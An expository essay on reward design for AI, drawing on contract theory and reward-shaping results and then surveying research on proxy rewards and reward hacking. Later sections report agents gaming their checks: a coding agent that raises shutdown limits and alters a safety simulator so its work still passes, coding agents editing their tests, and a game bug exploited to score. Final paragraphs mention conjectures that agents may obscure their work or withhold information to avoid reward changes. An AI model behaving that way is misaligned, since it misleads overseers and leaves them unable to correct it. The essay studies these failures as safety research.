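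An agent can also optimise well while holding mistaken beliefs about the world. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a principal who knows how actions lead to outcomes and an agent who is partly wrong about this. In 20 small random problems, the principal promised higher payments on average than when both held correct beliefs, but paid less and ended up better off. The agent received less than it expected. A principal can achieve this by promising large payments for outcomes that the agent wrongly considers likely.

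A designer who gives up nothing by issuing rewards gains nothing from that saving, so the agent's mistakes can only hurt her. With a linear reward, the danger depends on how badly the agent misjudges averages. If it may be wrong by up to 5 about any action's average output, it may overrate a bad action by 5 and underrate work by 5. A scale of 4 then secures 62 instead of 72, and increasing the scale cannot recover those 10 units. Trial-and-error training reduces the problem in the training environment, because the agent earns reward there for what actually happens, but the mistakes can return if the agent works somewhere different.

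### Rewarding value instead of a count

In the examples so far, output is measured in units of value. Designers often have a raw count instead, such as the number of relevant articles that a search system finds. Suppose n articles are worth 10√n to a researcher, so that 36 articles are worth 60 and 100 articles are worth 100. The system can either find 36 articles for certain or try a method that finds 100 half the time and none the other half.

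A system that earns a fixed reward for each article will prefer the gamble, which yields 50 articles on average, to a certain 36. The researcher would prefer the 36, which are worth 60 to her, because the gamble is worth only 50 on average. If the reward for n articles is 10√n, the system makes the same choice as the researcher. This reward is linear in the articles' value to her, though not in their number.

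No other kind of reward works for every gamble. Let v be the value of a result, on a scale from 0 to 100. The designer is indifferent between a sure value of 100q and a gamble that yields 100 with probability q and otherwise 0. A reward function r that ranks all gambles as she does must also treat these two as equal, so

r(100q) = (1 − q) × r(0) + q × r(100).

As q goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from r(0) to r(100). The line must slope upward for the agent to prefer better results. The reward is therefore a positive multiple of value, plus a constant.

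This argument applies whenever the designer doesn't know which gambles the agent will be able to choose between. It assumes that she cares about the average of v, and it doesn't rely on worst cases. The reward here is linear in value, much as pay is linear in utility in Carroll's version for parties with known utility functions.

### Rewarding progress before the end

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so a learning system gets little feedback at the start. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. These extra rewards are not part of what the designer values, so they can lead the agent away from it.

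Klassen (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent moves back and forth along a row of positions with a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip. By repeating the trip endlessly, it can earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

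Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a soccer robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball, since these rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

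Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s, or situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the four positions before the goal can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns an extra 3, and a step back takes 3 away. A round trip therefore lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added these rewards.

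If γ is 1, the extra rewards over a whole task add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, because the gains and losses in between cancel. As long as every final state has the same potential, the agent's choices cannot affect this total. A firm could do something similar by paying a salesperson an advance when a customer asks for a quote and taking it back if the customer drops out. Limited liability may prevent the firm from taking the money back, but a designer can always use a negative reward.

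With discounting, the formula has to include γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. If the designer used the plain difference in potential, the agent would gain 3 and then lose 3 one step later, when the loss counts for only 2.97, so it would come out slightly ahead each time. Under the correct formula, the agent gains 2.97 on the first move and the later loss of 3 also counts for 2.97, so the two cancel.

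Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward can make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. A shaping reward without a potential may be harmless in the environment the designer has in mind, but there is some environment in which it misleads the agent. A designer who cannot list the agent's possible actions may not know which environment she has. Like Carroll's theorem, this is a worst-case result, but it concerns when the agent earns reward rather than how much it earns for each output.

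The later paper *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged for every possible task in an environment, it also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. One possible task has no reward, so every policy is equally good at it. The added reward must preserve this tie, so on its own it earns every policy the same total. Adding it to any other task therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount. This is useful because training often stops at a policy that is good but not the best.

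Skalse and Abate identify all the ways to change a reward function without changing the ranking of policies in a known environment. The designer can add potential-based shaping, multiply the reward by a positive number, or move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. The last method requires her to know the probability of each result. Suppose she believes an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, so she adds 5 to the reward for the first and subtracts 5 from the reward for the second. If the action actually leads to the first state 70% of the time, she has raised its average reward by 2. Potential-based shaping does not require her to know these probabilities.

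The 1999 theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the best policies also stay the same when potentials change during training, as long as the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent reaches it. Bahrpeyma writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many current systems adjust their shaping rewards during training, as estimates improve or human feedback changes. It is not yet known how fast these rewards can change without making learning unstable. The guarantee covers only which policies are best, not how quickly training finds them. Klassen suggests choosing potentials close to the most the agent can expect to earn from each state, because learning would be easy if they matched that amount exactly.

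### The case for bounded rewards

Work on language models often favours rewards that level off. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes two examples. Fu and colleagues (2025) concluded that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then flatten. Wang and colleagues (2024) transformed the reward to put more weight on improving poor answers.

If value itself levels off, such a reward may simply be linear in value. The harder case is *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* itself, which finds that the best reward is not linear even when the designer knows the value of each response. It treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds, as in a contract. The reward must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the model pays the KL penalty. After training, the probability of a response is proportional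 to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(r/β).

Raising the reward for one response makes it more likely and all the others less likely. This raises the average value only if that response is better than the average the model would otherwise deliver. The designer should therefore give the full reward B to every response whose value is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The best threshold equals the average value the trained model delivers.

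For example, suppose responses can be worth 0, 50 or 100, and B is twice β. The table shows the average value after training for two reference models.

| Reference model's chances of 0, 50 and 100 | Linear reward | Full reward for 100 only | Full reward for 50 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 67.5 | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| 50%, 49%, 1% | 38.8 | 30.0 | 44.9 |

A threshold reward is best in both rows, as the theorem implies, but the best threshold differs between them. The linear reward comes second in both and doesn't depend on knowing how likely the reference model is to produce each response. A misplaced threshold can do considerably worse than the linear reward.

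In practice, the designer has to estimate the threshold by sampling responses to each prompt from the reference model, and the experiments use ten samples per prompt. About one time in nine, ten samples from the first model in the table would include no response worth 100, and the designer would set the threshold too low. The proposed method therefore replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, which is less sensitive to small errors near the threshold.

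The Stackelberg result does not contradict Carroll's, because the two designers know different things. The model in the Stackelberg game can choose any distribution over responses, and the designer knows how much each distribution subtracts from the model's payoff. She is closer to the textbook principal, who can list every action and whose best scheme often has a jump.

The result also depends on the limit on the reward. Doubling the linear reward for the first model would raise the average value from 67.5 to 88.2, a much larger gain than any change of shape can produce under the original limit. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* opens with an example of the same effect. A reference model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards raises the chance of a neutral answer to 23%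 and the average value to 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise them to 69% and 1.69. With only two responses, the second reward is still linear in value but three times as steep, so the whole improvement comes from the larger scale.

A designer might still want to limit the reward, because the limit also bounds how far training can move the model from its reference. The experiments suggest why that helps. They used the reward to steer models during text generation, without retraining them. When the reward had no limit and a strong influence, responses scored higher on the reward model, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40% of them to be at least as good as the unsteered model's. With a tight enough limit, this did not happen.

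A plain cap had mixed effects on the reward model's scores, because it treats all responses above the limit as equally good. In one set of tests, it raised the average score from 3.26 to 3.29 with one steering method and lowered it from 3.10 to 2.96 with another. The S-shaped reward scored 3.40 and 3.37, respectively. Averaged across all the tests, GPT-4 rated responses from the S-shaped reward as good as or better than those of each alternative about two thirds of the time. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the S-shaped reward did better.

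If a high score always meant a valuable response, the strongly steered model would have produced better answers. The main reason for a limit is therefore that the reward model makes errors. Carroll's principal does not have this problem because she can reward output itself.

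## Whether the reward measures what the designer values

Most results that favour a linear scheme assume that it rewards output itself, but an AI designer often has to reward a proxy, such as the number of tests a program passes or the score another model gives to an answer. If the proxy greatly overstates the value of some action the agent can take, a reward that is linear in the proxy will steer the agent toward that action. Whether the reward is linear or uses a threshold may then matter much less than what it measures.

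### How much measurement error costs

Let E[m] be the average score of an action and E[y] its average value. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the agent does. As in the error-free calculation, a reward of α per point ensures that the agent's chosen action has an average score no lower than the known action's score minus c₀/α. The measure may understate the known action by ε and overstate the chosen one by ε. The designer can therefore count on

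E[y] ≥ E₀ − c₀/α − 2ε.

In the example where work produces 75 on average at a cost of 12, a scale of 4 guarantees 72 when the measure is exact. With ε = 5, it guarantees 75 − 3 − 10 = 62. A larger scale reduces the 3 units lost to the agent's costs but not the 10 lost to measurement error, so the guarantee stays below 65.

The bound on the error has to hold for every action, including those the designer hasn't thought of. If she compares scores with true value in a thousand past cases, she learns only how accurate the measure is for what agents have already done. Suppose the measure is exact for work, but the agent also has a free action that produces nothing and still earns a high score. Work is worth 4 × 75 − 12 = 288 to the agent, so the agent switches if the other action scores more than 72. If actions can inflate the score without limit, the reward guarantees the designer nothing. No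 other reward that rises with the score would help, because a free action with the highest score earns the most under all of them. Carroll rules out theft of output for a similar reason.

The scale matters, however, if inflating the score has a cost for the agent. Suppose an exploit scores 200 and produces nothing, but has a cost of 100, perhaps because the training objective penalises behaviour so unlike the reference model's. The agent prefers the exploit to working if 200α − 100 is more than 75α − 12, which is true when the scale α is above about 0.7.

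| Reward scale | Guarantee against actions the measure scores correctly | Does the agent take the exploit? | Does it if the reward stops rising at a score of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45 | No | No |
| 0.7 | 57.9 | No | No |
| 3.5 | 71.6 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 72 | Yes | Yes |

A steeper reward is always safer when the measure is right, but if the agent can inflate the measure with some effort, a steep reward makes that effort worthwhile. A cap can still help, as the last column shows. True output never exceeds 100 in this example, so a cap at 100 doesn't reduce the reward for honest work, and it lets the designer use a scale about five times as large. But the cap would do little against an exploit that took less effort and scored exactly 100.

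### Why poor measures favour weak incentives

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor cares only about total hours and will work, say, 10 hours without any incentive. Suppose the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to spend 5 hours on each, which gives a value of 25. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor spends every hour on speed and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is best in this situation, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

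The result is so stark because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. They also give a formula for less extreme cases, such as a teacher whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills while nobody can measure how well pupils learn to think. If the teacher is risk-neutral and still puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

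B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with effort on the measured one. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 0.5 when the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, and zero when the ratio is 1. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative and the best rate is above 1.

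A measure can also count things the designer does not value. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that pay based on such a measure generally fails to produce the ideal effort, even from a risk-neutral agent. In Holmström's version, measured performance is the sum of real work and manipulation, and the principal values only the work. Suppose each costs the agent half the square of the effort spent on it. Under a slope of α, the agent does α units of both, creating a value of α at a total cost of α². The best slope is therefore one half, compared with 1 if manipulation were impossible. If manipulation cost only a quarter as much, the best slope would be one fifth.

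Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and much larger damage to its reputation.

These arguments apply only in part to a designer who gives up nothing by giving reward. In the manipulation example, the principal wants a weak slope because she has to compensate the agent for effort spent on manipulation. A designer who doesn't have to compensate the agent receives α units of real work and would choose the steepest slope available. If manipulation does harm, there is again a case for a weak reward. For example, if each unit of manipulation destroys two units of value, the designer ends up with α − 2α, and the best slope is zero.

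The teacher and the contractor differ in the same way. With a ratio of one half, each extra unit of measured teaching displaces half a unit of unmeasured teaching, so a designer who can give reward for free gains by increasing the slope until no unmeasured teaching is left. The contractor's bonus for speed displaces something the job requires. So the economic case for weak rewards applies to AI when the reward draws effort away from something essential or encourages something harmful.

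A fixed fee is also useful only because the contractor does some work without a bonus. Similarly, a language model that has already learned to write well will keep doing many things that the reward doesn't measure. A network that learns only from reward starts with no such behavior, and it would learn nothing from a constant reward.

### Rewards that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the 1991 results to AI. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A self-driving car's designer can easily reward speed but can't easily reward consideration for other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less than its value would suggest.

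Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why gaps in a reward function can be more dangerous than gaps in a contract. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law, custom and the worker's reputation add unwritten terms. A robot with the same reward and no penalty for breakage has no reason to avoid the vase. They suggest that designers might also reward a system for wider results. For example, a system that labels photographs for a social network could earn reward for the network's growth and lose it for bad publicity. This comes closer to rewarding output itself, but one photograph has so little effect on such results that the system would learn slowly from them.

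*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* turns the multitask argument into a model of trained agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N aspects of quality, but the designer can evaluate only K of them. The agent gives the evaluation a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, and the designer's true objective a weight of 1 − λ. It then puts too little effort into the aspects that the designer doesn't evaluate. Wang and Huang use this to explain why language models give needlessly long answers and show *sycophancy*, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy.

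They argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of possible failures grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. The table shows this for a case where every pair interacts, the designer can evaluate five aspects per tool, all aspects matter equally, and quality is the square root of effort.

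| Tools | Aspects of quality | Share evaluated | Value lost if λ = 0.9 | Value lost if the agent responds only to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| 20 | 210 | 48% | 24% | 31% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 23% | 90% |

Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of reward hacking increases without limit. The last column fits that claim, but the one before it does not, because when the designer evaluates almost nothing, an agent with some concern for the true objective spends most of its effort on the many unevaluated aspects, and the loss shrinks again. As with the contractor, the outcome depends heavily on what the agent does without a reward.

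The model also leaves out the case where the designer can observe total value directly. If a score rises exactly with total value, an agent that maximises it divides its effort correctly, however many aspects of quality there are. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score is the least informative kind of evaluation because it compresses every aspect of quality into one number, but output in Carroll's model is also a single number.

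### When a proxy can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks a policy above one that is better under the true reward. The proxy may still rank two policies as equal when one is better.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable if the robot has to choose a definite set of rooms. The kitchen may stay dirty because cleaning it earns nothing, but the robot can never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms.

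Even the first reward fails once the robot can randomise. The robot might choose between cleaning the attic and the kitchen, and a gamble with a 60% chance of cleaning the attic and the bedroom and a 40% chance of cleaning nothing. The proxy values the first plan at 1 and the gamble at 1.2, but their true values are 2 and 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment where the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

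Expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the agent has fewer options. For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and does not treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and corrects a companion result. The theorem is little help to a designer who doesn't know which policies the agent might find.

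The theorem concerns whether a proxy can ever mislead, not how much harm it can do. A measure that is always within 5 of the true value is usually hackable, yet in the example the designer who uses it still gets 62 of a possible 75. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest studying proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

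### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the harm could be extreme if the agent is capable enough. They consider rewards that the designer fixes in advance and that depend only on outcomes. An agent that acts at random leaves the world much as it is, so it is useless but fairly safe. A highly capable agent with the wrong objective can bring about very unusual outcomes, most of which are bad.

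In their example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent raises the limits that trigger a shutdown and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward has to contain:

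information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that compares the level of value the designer considers safe with the level an agent would reach by pursuing an unrelated objective. The factor 1/p appears because the designer cannot know which outcomes will be possible, so she has to describe enough good ones for at least one to be within reach.

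Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a reward might need to cover millions or billions of them. The bound depends heavily on such assumptions. If the safe level is 0.5, the level under an unrelated objective is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is much less than a designer could supply. D would reach a terabyte only if the level under an unrelated objective were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

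The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's preferences have far more structure, so the theorem identifies a way capable agents can go wrong but doesn't show how likely it is.

### What trained agents have done

Experiments give more direct evidence about the effect of capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks in an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). The tasks were controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions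 or the quality of its observations.

With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents achieved a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. For example, one traffic system controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, leaving its passengers stuck there so that the many cars already on the highway could keep moving quickly.

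Greater capability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, one reward encouraged the agent to survive for a long time without shooting. Larger networks generally earned higher game scores under this reward because they steered better. However, some agents survived by exploiting a bug that kept the plane still while the game continued.

Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked only this correlation would have had little warning of the flaw. The correlation measures how well the two rewards agree over typical behaviour, but the guarantee of 62 requires them to agree closely for whatever the agent eventually does.

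Language models have shown the same kinds of behaviour as these small simulated agents. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini that measured how readily language models exploit test cases, and they note reports of coding agents modifying the tests meant to check their work. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also reports reward hacking in its steering experiments, where limiting the reward reduced it. Wang and Huang quote Lin, a former leader of the team behind the Qwen models, who wrote in March 2026 that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has useful tools, because the tools also give it more ways to score without doing the task.

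This evidence shows that trained agents find actions their designers did not intend, and that greater capability can make the results of a flawed reward worse. It doesn't show how often this happens in general, because the 2022 experiments used deliberately flawed rewards, and how often an agent exploits a test depends on the tests and on what the agent can change.

### Combining several measures

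One reply is that a designer can correct a bad measure with other measures. If measured performance is the sum of work and manipulation, and an audit can measure manipulation separately, the designer can subtract manipulation from measured performance, leaving only work. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, studies this for firms that use a *balanced scorecard*, a set of measures covering different parts of an employee's job. If the firm can base pay on all of these measures, a well-designed scorecard can perfectly align the interests of owners and employees.

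A weighted sum of measures is an affine reward, like the best contract in Carroll's version with several observable quantities. But Carroll's principal can observe output and uses the other quantities to judge the cost of an action, while here the measures have to substitute for output.

Combining measures also combines their errors. If the performance score can be wrong by up to 5 and the audit by up to 3, the difference between them can be wrong by up to 8. The guarantee at a scale of 4 is then 75 − 3 − 16 = 56, compared with 62 for a single measure with an error of at most 5. The audit is still worthwhile if the performance score alone could be wrong by much more than 8.

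The weights also depend on the designer's knowledge of what the agent can do. An audit that detects one kind of manipulation can miss another that raises the performance score. Adding measures reduces the number of such gaps, but an agent whose possible actions are unknown may find one that remains.

### Optimising less

Another reply is to limit how hard the agent pursues the reward. In the example with the costly exploit, lowering the scale from 4 to 0.7 stops the agent from inflating the score and still guarantees 57.9. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same effect, and stopping training early can prevent the agent from finding the exploit.

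Marklund and colleagues support this approach by proving that, however little information a designer can give about her preferences, there is some reward that an agent can optimise to a limited extent and do better on average than an agent that knows nothing about the environment or her preferences. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It does not establish how much optimisation is safe, and the sudden declines that Pan and colleagues found suggest that the designer may not notice that she is nearing the limit.

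The reference policy provides a practical baseline for judging a proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the proxy correlates with true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. If the trained policy gets at least as much true reward as the reference policy, training has done no harm on average, though much of the possible value may remain unrealised.

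When the measure is accurate, limiting optimisation leaves the designer worse off. At a scale of 0.7, the designer gets about 14 fewer units than the 72 that a scale of 4 would secure. Marklund and colleagues also point out that much of the promise of very capable systems lies in finding solutions that people don't know, and a system that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find them.

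### Revising the reward

A designer can also change the reward after seeing what the agent does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it.

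Marklund and colleagues likewise limit their theorem to rewards fixed in advance. They suggest that an agent could do better if it received feedback as it worked, asked about outcomes it was unsure of, and used its surroundings to learn what the designer wants. Wang and Huang describe a similar practice at Anthropic, where developers of the coding agent Claude Code record each failure in lasting instructions and periodically use those corrections in training.

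How much this helps depends on whether new actions keep appearing. In Liu's model of successive agents, a principal who sees what earlier agents chose can improve her guarantee, and she learns most when the set of possible actions stays the same. If an agent gains new tools while a designer is correcting its reward, new exploits may appear as she fixes old ones. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually block any particular failure once she knows about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

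Revision also depends on the designer noticing the problem and being able to act on it. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, but they have only a partial argument for this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent which expects a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent it. Even without such resistance, some failures are too damaging to learn from. In the electricity example, the number of outages would keep falling until the blackout.
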